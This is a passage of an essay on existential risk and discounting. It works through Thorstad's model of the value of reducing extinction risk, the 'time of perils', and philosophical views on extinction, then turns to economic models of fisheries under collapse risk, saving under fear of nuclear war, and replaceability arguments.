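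A century counts only if people survive it. At 20 per cent, the first century is therefore worth 0.8v on average, the second 0.64v, and so on, which adds up to 4v. If H is the chance of extinction in each century, the future is worth

v(1 − H)/H

Suppose people halve the risk in this century and it then returns to 20 per cent. Their chance of surviving the century rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Surviving it is worth 5v (v for this century and 4v for later ones), so the 10-point rise is worth 0.5v. If people halve the risk in every century, the future is worth 9v instead of 4v, a gain of 5v.

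Halving the risk for this century alone is worth 0.5v, whatever the risk is. Halving it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent removes only one percentage point, but surviving the century is then worth 50v, because people can expect many more centuries afterwards. Lowering this century's risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent.

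In Thorstad's model, a bigger danger is less important to deal with because the danger lasts forever, and people who survive one century will probably not survive many more. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) notes that people often assume the opposite, because a bigger danger seems more important to deal with. That assumption is correct if the danger is temporary.

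Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing the risk of extinction has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. He points out that lowering this century's risk by one part in a trillion would be worth at most a trillionth of v. With about eight billion people, that is less than one year of life for one person. Helping several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

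But 0.5v is still half a century of life for everyone in the world, or about 400 billion years of life. If governments could halve this century's risk for a trillion dollars, they would pay about $2.50 per year of life. It is unclear whether anyone could halve the risk at that price, but the model does not support doing nothing.

The results also depend on v staying the same. If later centuries are more valuable, perhaps because more people live in them, reducing the risk now is worth more. Thorstad considers a future in which the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as the present one, and the hundredth a hundred times. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent is then worth 2.5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 22.5v, and if it grows with the cube, about 300v. Value might grow with the cube if people settled space in every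 direction at once. Thorstad doubts that this will start soon or continue indefinitely, and notes that demographers expect the population to shrink.

He gives an example close to the case for living in the present. If you have a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will have a long and happy life if you survive, it makes sense to put a lot of effort into surviving. But if that daily risk lasts for the next year, you will almost certainly die before the year ends, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time you have.

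This is right if you can reduce the danger on only one day. If the risk is 20 per cent a day, you will survive four more days on average. Halving today's risk adds half a day, which might not be worth a morning's work. Halving the risk on every day raises the average from four days to nine. You would still almost certainly die within the year, but most people would give up a morning for five more days.

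### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to hold both that risk is high now and that reducing it is very valuable is to suppose that the danger will soon pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". He imagined civilisations suddenly gaining the power to destroy themselves, and thought that some would learn to control it while others perished. Ord holds a similar view, and the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history, an unusually influential time.

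Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and 0.1 per cent in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100v. That is 200 times the gain if the risk stays at 20 per cent in every century. The table shows how quickly the gain shrinks if the dangerous period lasts longer.

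| Centuries at 20% risk | Gain from halving this century's risk, if later risk is 1% | Gain if later risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10v | 100v |
| 2 | 8v | 80v |
| 5 | 4v | 41v |
| 10 | 1.8v | 14v |
| 20 | 0.6v | 1.9v |
| 50 | 0.5v | 0.5v |

If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, people have only about a 1 per cent chance of reaching safety, so surviving the first century matters much less.

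Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Going from 20 per cent a century to 0.1 per cent requires a 200-fold reduction. Pessimists usually think the risk is high because technology has become very powerful, and it will probably become more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hoped that people would become wiser too, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. If countries learnt to act together, they would care about everybody's safety and not only their own citizens'. This would make safety less than six times as important to India and China, which each have more than a sixth of the world's population, and about 25 times as important to the United States, which has about 4 per cent. Improvements such as coded locks on weapons and fewer nuclear states would also reduce the risk by far less than 200-fold.

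Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed an economic reason for the risk to fall. In his model, people produce both consumption, C, and safety, S, and the risk at any time is proportional to

C^ε / S^β

where ε and β say how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their happiness, and they have more to lose if they die. It therefore becomes worthwhile to move workers and researchers into safety. If consumption does not raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it, the risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero. This is fast enough to satisfy the condition for a real chance of avoiding disaster forever.

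Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several objections. The dangers that most worry pessimists, such as engineered diseases and misaligned artificial intelligence, come more from new technology than from consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could push one towards it, and Ord thinks this is the bigger risk. Finally, the model describes what people would do if they spent their money optimally. In practice, each country would prefer others to pay for safety, and politicians think about the next election.

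A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected, without having checked, that the result depends mostly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly. If so, the model gives little independent reason to expect the risk to fall, because its assumptions already include something close to that conclusion.

Another possibility is that people will settle other planets. If people lived on ten worlds, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. Thorstad replies that this would help mainly against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand. An engineered disease could travel to Mars on the settlers' ships, and a hostile superintelligence that controlled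 the Earth would probably spread to other planets too. Settlements around distant stars might be safe from each other, but building them would take many thousands of years.

Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, but agrees that reducing individual risks is not enough. He suspects that without a real game-changer, "in the long run we're stuffed". Some people hope that artificial intelligence will be the game-changer, by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage all the other risks. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many separate questions.

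The best reply to Thorstad may be that the time of perils only has to be possible for reducing risk now to be worth much more. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.1 per cent after this century, and a 90 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 10v, nearly all of it from the chance that the risk falls. Even a one-in-200 chance of that fall raises the value from 0.5v to 1v. Thorstad's doubts seem reasonable, but they would have to be very strong to make this possibility negligible.

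The same reasoning can produce extreme results, though. If people brought the later risk down to one in a million per century, halving this century's risk would gain 100,000v. Someone who thought such a reduction had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening would still value the precaution at 100v. The answer then depends almost entirely on guesses about the distant future that nobody can check.

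### Does the date of extinction matter?

All these calculations assume that another century of human life is good. In his 2002 paper *On Becoming Extinct*, the philosopher James Lenman questioned whether the timing of human extinction matters from an impersonal, timeless point of view.

Humanity ends in 2100 in one possible history and ten thousand years later in another. People in both have good lives until the end, and both include a generation with nobody to follow it. The second history contains many more people, but if the number of people doesn't matter in itself, it is hard to see what makes that history better. Lenman also rejects the idea that an early end would spoil the story of humanity, because he does not think human history has a natural narrative shape.

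The simplest reply is that the number of lives matters. If a good life makes the world better, then ten thousand more years of good lives make it much better. Thorstad assumes this when he gives every century in his model a value of v. But if every additional good life adds some value, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion". Many people find it hard to accept, so Lenman's opponents cannot take for granted that more lives are better.

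A second reply is that people create valuable things besides their own lives, such as scientific knowledge, art and music. Some of these take centuries to develop, and an early end would leave many unfinished. Lenman could ask why it is better for the universe to contain more symphonies if it isn't better for it to contain more people. That objection is fair for symphonies that resemble those we already have, but less convincing for discoveries that nobody has made yet.

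Another natural argument for delaying extinction is by analogy with the death of one person. Everybody dies, but it is usually better to die at eighty than at twenty. Lenman has a good answer, which is that someone who dies at twenty loses the next sixty years, whereas people who are never born do not exist to lose anything.

A disaster also kills people who are already alive, and they lose a great deal. Even from a timeless point of view, on which some generation has to suffer the end, delay can still reduce the loss because it gives humanity more time to find a gentler end. A nuclear war that killed eight billion people would be far worse for its victims than a slow fall in the birth rate that eventually left nobody to have children.

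Nobody makes decisions from a timeless point of view. A doctor does not let a patient die on the grounds that some patient has to die eventually, and governments have particular responsibilities to the people they govern. Lenman himself thinks we have good reason to care when the disaster happens if we take the point of view of our own generation, with its children and hopes. His argument is therefore a poor defence of step 5, because it challenges one explanation of why delay is worthwhile but not the one based on the interests of living people.

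### What delay is worth to people alive now

Those interests may be enough to justify large precautions. Suppose a woman would live exactly forty more years without a disaster. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, she has about an 8.5 per cent chance of dying in one, which shortens her life by about 21 months on average. Halving h for those forty years would reduce that loss by about ten months. It makes no difference to her whether the reduction continues after her death, so a reduction lasting a few decades can be worth nearly as much to living people as a permanent one.

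Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made the case in more detail in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They estimated that a set of precautions the United States could take over ten years against nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous artificial intelligence would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

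If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a reduction of that size saves about 330,000 American lives on average, at a cost of roughly $1.2 million each. US government agencies usually consider a safety measure worthwhile even if it costs more than $10 million per life saved. They base this figure on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average.

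The precautions therefore seem well worth their cost, even if we ignore the benefits to foreigners and future generations. They would also reduce the harm from smaller pandemics and wars, which would kill many people without ending civilisation. They would cost just over 0.1% of national income, so people should still be able to afford other precautions.

The weak point is the estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. At $10 million per life, the precautions would still be worth $400 billion if they reduced the risk by only 0.012 percentage points, so Shulman and Thornley's estimate could be eight times too high without changing their conclusion. But estimates of these risks differ by much more than a factor of eight. If the danger is a hundred times smaller than Ord thinks, and the precautions reduce it by correspondingly less, the American lives saved from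 an existential catastrophe would not be enough to justify the spending. Assessing each precaution separately would be better, because some, such as monitoring new diseases, are likely to be worth their cost anyway.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on future generations partly for political reasons. Counting everyone who might ever live might require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for a tiny reduction in risk, which voters would never accept. They think governments could get most of the available reduction in risk by applying ordinary cost-benefit tests consistently. Thorstad also allows that some precautions may be cheap enough for their benefits to living people alone to justify them.

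Cost-benefit tests of this kind count only the years of life that people now alive would lose, so they give no weight to a disaster that happens after all of those people are dead.

### Living without successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks a disaster that happens after we die would be bad for us too. In *Death and the Afterlife*, lectures published in 2013, he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people everywhere have become infertile. Nobody in the novel dies early as a result, but no one will come after them.

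Scheffler conjectures that many people in these situations would lose interest in much of what they now do. A scientist looking for a cancer treatment that might take fifty years to develop, for example, would obviously have little reason to continue. Scheffler thinks people would also lose interest in writing novels, maintaining traditions and perhaps even reading history, because they value these activities partly as contributions to something that will outlast them.

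If he is right, step 5 has a further problem. It tells people to take the most benefit now because the disaster is coming, but the prospect of the disaster reduces the benefits available. Relief from pain and a good meal would presumably still be worth having, but someone who had hoped to spend the remaining years writing a great novel might no longer have much reason to write it.

Nobody can test this conjecture properly, and people would probably react in different ways. Harry Frankfurt, commenting in the same book, argued that many things people value for their own sake, such as friendship and music, would keep their value. Susan Wolf thought people might recover from their first despair and find meaning in looking after one another. People who know they are dying often do, although they usually expect others to live on.

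Scheffler also has to explain why people don't feel like this already, since humanity will not last forever. He discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. Most people find this funny, because the end is billions of years away. Wolf asks whether Alvy's reasoning might also be mistaken when the end is close. If eventual extinction does not make homework pointless, it is not obvious why extinction in a hundred years would.

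Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book in *Boston Review*, compared the problem to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which each investor's profits come from later investors. If our lives have value only because of the next generation, and theirs only because of the one after, then the last generation's lives have no value. The lives of the generation before them then have no value either, and so on back to ours.

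This follows only if lives have no value of their own. Suppose instead that each generation's lives are worth 1 in themselves, plus half of what the next generation's lives are worth. The last generation's lives are then worth 1, the previous generation's 1.5, and the generation's before that 1.75. Lives ten generations before the end are worth 1.999, and the value can never rise above 2. The half is arbitrary, but this calculation gives a possible answer to both Wolf and Johnston. On these figures, people lose half the value of their lives if the disaster comes just after they die, and almost nothing if it comes three hundred years later.

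## How far a risk of disaster should shift weight to the present

Even people who cannot prevent a disaster have to decide how much to save for later. A benefit due in thirty years is worth nothing if civilisation ends in twenty, so it makes sense to value it less because of that possibility. This is the best version of the argument for living for the present, and economists have applied much the same reasoning to the risk of an individual's death for sixty years.

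### Adding the risk to the discount rate

In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) considered someone who does not know how long they will live. Spending in a future year benefits this person only if they are still alive, so Yaari multiplied the discounted value of that spending by the chance of surviving to that year.

The same calculation works for a disaster. If h stays constant and the risk is spread evenly through each year, the chance of getting through t years is e^(−ht). The discount rate alone reduces a benefit t years away to e^(−rt) of its value. Multiplying the two gives

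e^(−rt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(r + h)t)

A fixed risk h of losing everything therefore affects plans exactly as raising the discount rate from r to r + h would. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* sets r to zero, so the chance of dying is the only reason to prefer earlier benefits. The table also sets r to zero, which leaves the risk of disaster as the only reason.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Weight of a benefit 1 year away | 10 years away | 30 years away | 100 years away |
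|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 10% | 90% | 37% | 5% | 0.005% |

If the risk of disaster is 1 per cent a year, a benefit thirty years away loses about a quarter of its weight. That is a good reason to want a better return before tying up money for decades, but it hardly affects plans for next year. The risk would have to be about 10 per cent a year to make a pension thirty years away nearly worthless. The record since 1945 almost rules out a constant chance of nuclear war that high. Even at 10 per cent, someone should prefer 200 next year to 100 today. They should prefer the 100 only if they think disaster is more likely than not within the year.

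The economist Nicholas Stern made an allowance of this kind in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He saw no good reason to care less about people merely because they live later. But they might never live, so he discounted the future by 0.1 per cent a year for the chance of extinction, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. He added roughly 1.3 per cent a year because he expected later generations to be richer and to gain less from each extra pound. The economist Martin Weitzman thought this total of 1.4 per cent far too low and preferred 6 per cent. A benefit a century away keeps 25 per cent of its weight at Stern's rate and about a quarter of 1 per cent at Weitzman's, and hardly any of that difference has to do with extinction.

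Suppose a household cares about its descendants as much as about itself, and doubling its spending always adds the same amount to its satisfaction. It should then divide its savings among the years from now on in proportion to their weights. Those weights add up to 1/(r + h), so it should spend a fraction r + h of its savings each year. With $100,000 in savings and r at 3 per cent, it should spend $3,000 in the first year if there is no risk, $4,000 if h is 1 per cent and $13,000 if h is 10 per cent. Even at 10 per cent, when the average wait for the end of the world is only ten years, it keeps $87,000 for later.

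The risk of one's own death need not shift spending to the present. Yaari showed that people who can buy fair annuities, which pay an income for life, have no reason to spend faster because they might die. If 1 per cent of customers die each year, the insurer can use their money to pay the survivors about 1 per cent more, which offsets the reason to spend early. No insurer can do this for a disaster that kills all its customers at once. For someone with a good pension, a 1 per cent risk of such a disaster is therefore a stronger reason to spend now than a 1 per cent risk of dying from some other cause that leaves most customers alive.

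A person's risk of dying, however, increases with age. *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality* (Milevsky, 2011) gives the example of a 65-year-old whose chance of dying starts at 0.81 per cent a year but rises so steeply that they have only a 5 per cent chance of reaching 100. If it stayed at 0.81 per cent, they would have a 75 per cent chance. A civilisation whose yearly risk of disaster is constant is more like the second case, so it has less reason than a pensioner to live for the present.

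The combined rate also applies only to benefits that the disaster would destroy. Stored food is useless after an event that kills everyone, but it is worth more than usual after a war that leaves the survivors hungry, so the risk of such a war is a reason to save more.

### Fishing under the threat of collapse

The calculations above assume that what people use now has no effect on h. Fisheries are a good example for studying cases where it does. Ren (2014), in *Essays on Natural Resources Management with Potential Regime Shift*, mentions the cod fishery off Newfoundland, which had supported the local economy for hundreds of years. Modern fishing vessels brought a boom in the twentieth century, and in 1992 the stock collapsed. About 40,000 people lost their jobs, and Newfoundland's population fell by a tenth over the following decade.

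*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) works out how a single manager should run a fishery that might suffer a sudden change of this kind. The change may wipe out the fish or only make them multiply more slowly. The chance of it happening each year may be fixed or may rise as the stock shrinks. The manager earns a constant price for each tonne caught, which we can set at 1.

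Take the case where the fish disappear for good. Let s be the stock, G(s) its yearly growth and h(s) the yearly chance of collapse when the stock is s. If the manager catches exactly G(s) each year, the stock stays at s. A catch of G(s) every year until the collapse is worth G(s)/(r + h(s)), because the combined rate applies to it. A manager who starts with a larger stock, S, can also sell the surplus straight away, so the total value of fishing down to s and staying there is

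(S − s) + G(s)/(r + h(s))

At the best stock, leaving one more tonne in the sea adds as much to the second part as it takes from the first. Differentiating with respect to s, setting the result to zero and rearranging gives

G′(s) = r + h(s) + h′(s)G(s)/(r + h(s))

G′(s) is the extra growth from leaving one more tonne, which is the yearly return on that tonne. The manager wants a return of at least r because later money counts for less. The second term, h(s), compensates for the chance that the tonne will vanish in a collapse before anyone catches it. The last term accounts for how the extra tonne protects the rest of the fishery. When more fish make a collapse less likely, h′(s) is negative, so this term lowers the return the manager should demand and favours leaving more fish.

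If the risk is fixed, h′(s) is zero and the rule becomes G′(s) = r + h. Suppose that r is 3 per cent and that the fish multiply by 20 per cent a year when they are scarce, with this rate falling steadily to zero as the stock approaches the most the sea can hold. With no threat, the manager should keep the stock at 42.5 per cent of that maximum. A fixed 1 per cent chance of collapse each year lowers the figure to 40 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance lowers it to 17.5 per cent. If the chance is 17 per cent or more, the manager should catch everything at once, because the growth rate of the fish never exceeds r + h. Taking everything now can therefore be the right policy, but a modest risk falls far short of justifying it.

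If the manager can change the risk, the last term may outweigh the second. For example, the chance of collapse might be 5 per cent when the stock is at 42.5 per cent. If raising the stock by one percentage point cuts this chance by more than about 0.08 percentage points, the manager should leave more fish than if there were no threat. If it cuts the chance by less, the manager should fish harder. Polasky and colleagues therefore call this case ambiguous.

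Their general rule also covers changes that leave something behind. If V(s) is the value of the fishery after the change, it is

G′(s) = r + h(s)(1 − V′(s)) + h′(s)(G(s) − rV(s))/(r + h(s))

After a total collapse, V and V′ are both zero, which gives the rule derived above. If the fish merely multiply more slowly, the manager can still sell a spare tonne for 1, so V′ equals 1 and the second term vanishes. When the risk is also fixed, only r is left, and the manager should carry on as if there were no threat. A smaller stock will be best after the change, but reducing it early only loses money. When the risk is changeable, the last term remains. It is negative because a healthy fishery is worth more than a damaged one, so the manager should keep more fish.

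| | Nobody can change the risk | More fish means less risk |
|---|---|---|
| The stock collapses | Fish more | Depends on how strongly the risk responds |
| The fish multiply more slowly | No change | Fish less |

The argument for living for the present assumes a fixed risk of losing everything, the only one of the four cases that always favours heavier use. For nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, people can change at least part of the risk, so the case for heavier use depends on how much good restraint would do.

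A fishery's collapse also differs from a disaster in the strict sense, because the manager survives it. Polasky and colleagues note that an owner who fears a forest fire has a reason to cut the timber sooner. The owner can keep the money after the fire, but the proceeds of a dangerous technology would not survive the end of civilisation, so people would have to enjoy them before then.

### How strongly the risk must respond

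Nkuiya and Diekert (2023), in *Stochastic growth and regime shift risk in renewable resource management*, study a fishery that might close for good because of a collapse, an oil spill or a political ban. In their numerical example, the chance of closure each season is

0.8 × e^(−γy)

where y is the stock left in the water after fishing and γ measures how much protection it gives. If γ is zero, the chance is 80 per cent whatever the manager does. This is an enormous fixed risk, and yet the best policy leaves only about 11 per cent less fish than if there were no risk. One reason is that scarce fish are expensive to catch. Below a certain stock, catching another one costs more than it sells for, even if the fishery is about to close.

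As γ rises, the manager should at first leave more fish. Once γ passes 0.151, the best stock is larger than it would be without the threat, even though leaving a tenth more fish at that value makes closure only about 2 per cent less likely. The manager should leave the most when γ is 0.91, 1.3 times as much as without the threat. At much higher values, even a moderate stock makes closure very unlikely, so there is little point in leaving extra.

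The figure of 0.151 comes from one invented fishery and shouldn't be applied to nuclear weapons. But the example makes it hard to argue that a high risk must favour using things up, because even a slight ability to lower the risk can reverse that conclusion. Nkuiya and Diekert also find that when the risk responds strongly to the stock, a higher discount rate, which means caring less about the future, lowers the best stock level more than it would without the threat.

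Precaution can also become nearly pointless when shocks are very large. Polasky and colleagues describe a model by Brozović and Schlenker in which a system changes for the worse once it crosses a threshold. As random shocks get bigger, the system's manager should at first be more careful, but eventually care makes little difference to whether the system crosses the threshold.

### An exception for slower growth

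The result that slower growth never justifies heavier fishing depends on every tonne being worth the same. If fish are people's food, an extra meal is worth more when they are hungry. Ren and Polasky (2014), in *The optimal management of renewable resources*, allow for this and find that heavier fishing can be best for reasonable parameter values.

The version in Ren's thesis separates three effects. Leaving more fish may make the change less likely. It also gives people more to eat if the change happens and catches get smaller. But fish that will multiply more slowly are a worse investment, which is a reason to catch them now. In a model with only two periods and a small change, the manager should fish harder if

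(γ + θ) × proportional fall in later catch < proportional fall in the return on fish left in the sea

Here γ measures how quickly extra food loses its value as people eat more, whereas in Nkuiya and Diekert's formula it was the protection. θ measures how strongly the risk responds to the stock and is zero when the risk is fixed.

In Ren's simulations, the chance of the change is 10 per cent a year when the stock is at the level that would be best without a threat. If the change permanently lowers the number of fish the sea can hold by 5 per cent, heavier fishing is often best, provided γ is below about 2 and the risk responds weakly or not at all to the size of the stock. If it lowers the rate at which scarce fish multiply by 5 per cent, caution is best except for a very slow-growing species with a fixed risk and a γ below about 0.4. The type of damage matters because it affects how much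 the return falls relative to the catch. For a species that multiplies at 20 per cent a year, this ratio is about eleven times larger when the sea can hold fewer fish than when scarce fish multiply more slowly.

If the world survives but produces less, that is not a disaster in the strict sense. For such dangers, which include some effects of climate change, someone who wants to consume more now would need to show that saving had become a bad investment, not just that times will be hard.

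### When nobody knows the yearly chance

As the earlier example of two possible rates showed, uncertainty about h raises the chance of lasting a long time, so it also raises the weight of distant benefits. If h is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, a benefit thirty years away keeps 51 per cent of its weight, compared with 22 per cent if h is known to be their average, about 5 per cent.

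If the risk of disaster, h, is really 10 per cent, the benefit will probably never arrive and planning for it makes little difference, so the further ahead people look, the more they should plan as if the safer possibility were true. Milevsky does a similar calculation for a person whose death rate is uncertain, averaging the chance of survival over the paths the rate might take.

In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens when h could have any value, with high values less likely than low ones. If the possible values follow an exponential distribution with an average of m, the chance of getting through t years is

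1/(1 + mt)

and the effective discount rate at that distance is m/(1 + mt). With an m of 1 per cent, the rate starts at 1 per cent, falls to 0.5 per cent after a century and reaches 0.1 per cent after nine centuries. A benefit a thousand years away keeps 9 per cent of its weight, compared with 0.005 per cent if h were known to be 1 per cent. For a benefit thirty years away, the figures are 77 and 74 per cent. Uncertainty about h therefore matters a great deal to someone deciding where to bury nuclear waste, but very little to someone saving for retirement.

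The discount rate here falls with distance without leading people to abandon their plans, the tendency that often makes economists suspicious of such rates. After a century without a disaster, the person who made the plan would lower their estimate of h from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, exactly the rate the plan used for that point.

Weitzman made a similar argument about uncertain interest rates, also in 1998, and concluded that the far future should count at the lowest possible rate. Christian Gollier objected that one could equally well average the sums an investment might grow to, and then the highest possible rate would dominate. Economists have argued about this ever since, but the puzzle concerns returns on money. It doesn't arise when the only uncertainty is about h, because the overall chance of survival is then the average of the chances at each possible h.

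The effective rate falls only if h is not rising quickly. If dangerous technologies become available to more and more people, as in Sotos's example of a growing n, later years become riskier and deserve less weight. Someone who thinks this is likely has a better case for favouring the present, but also a stronger reason to stop n from growing.

### Generations that look after themselves

The analysis so far has assumed one manager who plans for the whole future. In reality each generation decides for itself, and those who take a risk may be dead before others suffer the consequences. *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) analyses a sequence of generations that care only about their own lifetimes.

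Each generation lives for two periods. Only the young decide whether to use a risky technology, and only they benefit from using it. Nobody knows whether it is dangerous, but if it is, each use might cause a catastrophe that harms both the young and the old, so the old have a stake in what the next generation does. People become more confident that the technology is safe each time it is used without harm, until a catastrophe shows everyone that it is dangerous and nobody uses it again.

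Say that using the technology is worth a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe, and that a dangerous technology causes one in a fifth of the periods when people use it. A generation that thought only about its youth would use it if the probability that it is dangerous was below 50 per cent. Thinking about old age can move this threshold in either direction:

- A generation may hold back because a safe use would encourage the next generation to use the technology too, exposing today's young when they are old.
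- A generation that expects the next one to use the technology anyway may decide to take the benefit first. If a catastrophe follows, it will at least put the next generation off.

The reasoning for taking the benefit first is close to the argument for living for the present, and it can be self-fulfilling. A range of equilibria is possible, and which one occurs depends on what each generation expects the next to do. The table compares this range with the threshold that would be best for all generations together.

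| Weight of the next period relative to this one | Thresholds that selfish generations might use | Best threshold for all generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% to 56% | 29% |
| 90% | 44% to 61% | 48% |
| 98% | 44% to 62% | 78% |

When the next period counts for half as much as this one, selfish generations take too many risks because they ignore the harm to the old. When it counts for 90 per cent as much, one of the equilibria is the policy a far-sighted planner would choose. At 98 per cent, selfish generations are too cautious because they ignore how much later generations would gain from finding out whether the technology is safe.

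A planner who cares more about the future would accept more risk because the catastrophe in this part of the model is temporary. It harms people for one period, and all their successors learn from it to avoid the technology. A disaster in the strict sense would leave no successors to learn from it, so the case for experimenting would be much weaker.

Pitsuwan also considers letting the old share the decision. Giving them equal power removes the excessive risk-taking but leaves only excessive caution. The best policy is an equilibrium most often when the old have some power but less than the young.

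### Do people who expect a disaster save less?

If people behaved as the combined rate recommends, those who expected a disaster would save less. The evidence on personal mortality partly supports this. *Uncertainty and Social Discount Rates* cites a 2001 study by Trostel and Taylor in which people discounted the future more as they got older, as one would expect if they had death in mind. *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability* found high discount rates among people in South Africa who thought they had little chance of surviving, but also among those who thought their chance was excellent, which r + h does not explain.

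Better evidence comes from Malawi, where Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler studied the arrival of free treatment for AIDS. People who lived near the clinics began to save more and to spend more on their children's education. People without HIV also responded to the lower risk of dying, so the change was not just due to the treatment making sick people well enough to work. People seem to plan further ahead when they expect to live longer. However, a villager who dies of AIDS can leave money to their children, and after a disaster there would be no children to leave it to. So expecting a disaster could have a larger effect than these studies suggest, if people believed in it as firmly as they believed in AIDS.

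In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod compared the saving rate in the United States since the Second World War with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when it thinks the danger of nuclear war has increased. Americans tended to save less when the clock was closer to midnight.

The clock is a poor measure of what ordinary households feared. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, and its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight. It also moved only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, so a match with saving rates could easily be coincidence. Saving in later years does not fit the pattern well either. In 1991 the clock moved back to seventeen minutes, the furthest from midnight it has ever been, but Americans saved a smaller share of their income in the 1990s than in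 the early 1980s, when it had stood at three or four. Rising share prices may explain why, since people whose investments are doing well feel less need to save. Share prices could equally have hidden an effect of fear in the earlier decades, or produced what looks like one.

A 1990 study by Slemrod compared about twenty rich countries, using surveys of how likely people thought a world war was. Where the share of people who thought war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about 4 points lower. An effect of this size is conceivable. If the extra 10 per cent of people each saw an even chance of war within ten years, they would put h at about 7 per cent, which would raise the national average by 0.7 percentage points. Under the household rule above, a country whose wealth was four times its yearly income would then spend nearly 3 per cent more of its income. But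 the countries also differ in their pensions, taxes and growth, among other things, and twenty countries are too few to separate the effects of all these differences.

In 1993, Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett found that Americans who had become less afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have increased their saving. Studying individuals avoids the problem of comparing countries, but someone who had become more hopeful for another reason, such as a better job, might have both worried less about war and saved more.

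Bond prices offer a more recent test. If investors came to expect a disaster, they would be less willing to lend money for thirty years, and long-term interest rates should rise. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around the releases of major artificial intelligence models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas greater fear of extinction should have raised them. Investors may have become less afraid, or they may have lowered their forecasts of economic growth, which would also reduce yields. With so few releases, other news could account for part of the fall. Most bond investors may also never think about extinction, in which case yields don't show how people would save if they did.

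## When one actor's restraint depends on the others

Unlike a manager who controls a whole fishery, actors who share a risk cannot choose how much of it to take, and each can answer a request for restraint by saying that someone else will do it anyway. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, saying in July 2002 that if Britain shut down its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* mentions a similar argument by Philip Hammond, a former foreign secretary.

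The excuse covers two situations. In the first, a rival takes the place that an actor leaves, so the total risk stays the same. In the second, the rivals carry on as before, so restraint removes the actor's own p from the total. For example, a state that scraps its nuclear weapons leaves no place for another state to take, so h falls by that state's share if its rivals don't react.

### When somebody else takes the job

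The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who is offered a job researching chemical weapons. George thinks nobody should do this research, but if he refuses, another chemist will accept. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses George to show the limits of a common reply to people who think their choices make no difference. The reply is that a small chance of making a difference may be worth acting on, as when a voter might decide an election. George doesn't have even a small chance of stopping the research, because another chemist will do it if he doesn't, a situation Venkatesh calls pre-emption.

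Pre-emption is common in markets. Where a government caps total carbon emissions and companies trade permits to emit, a household that uses less energy leaves more permits for others to buy. Some environmentalists therefore buy permits and leave them unused so that nobody can emit under them. Lowering the cap would do the same on a larger scale.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) applies the point to careers. If an engineer turns down a job at a petrochemical company, someone else will probably take it, so accepting it harms people only if she causes more emissions than her replacement would. She might even do more good by taking the job and giving much of her salary to charity. MacAskill does not extend this argument to working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, partly because he thinks the moral objections to those jobs are much stronger,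 whatever the jobs' consequences.

 

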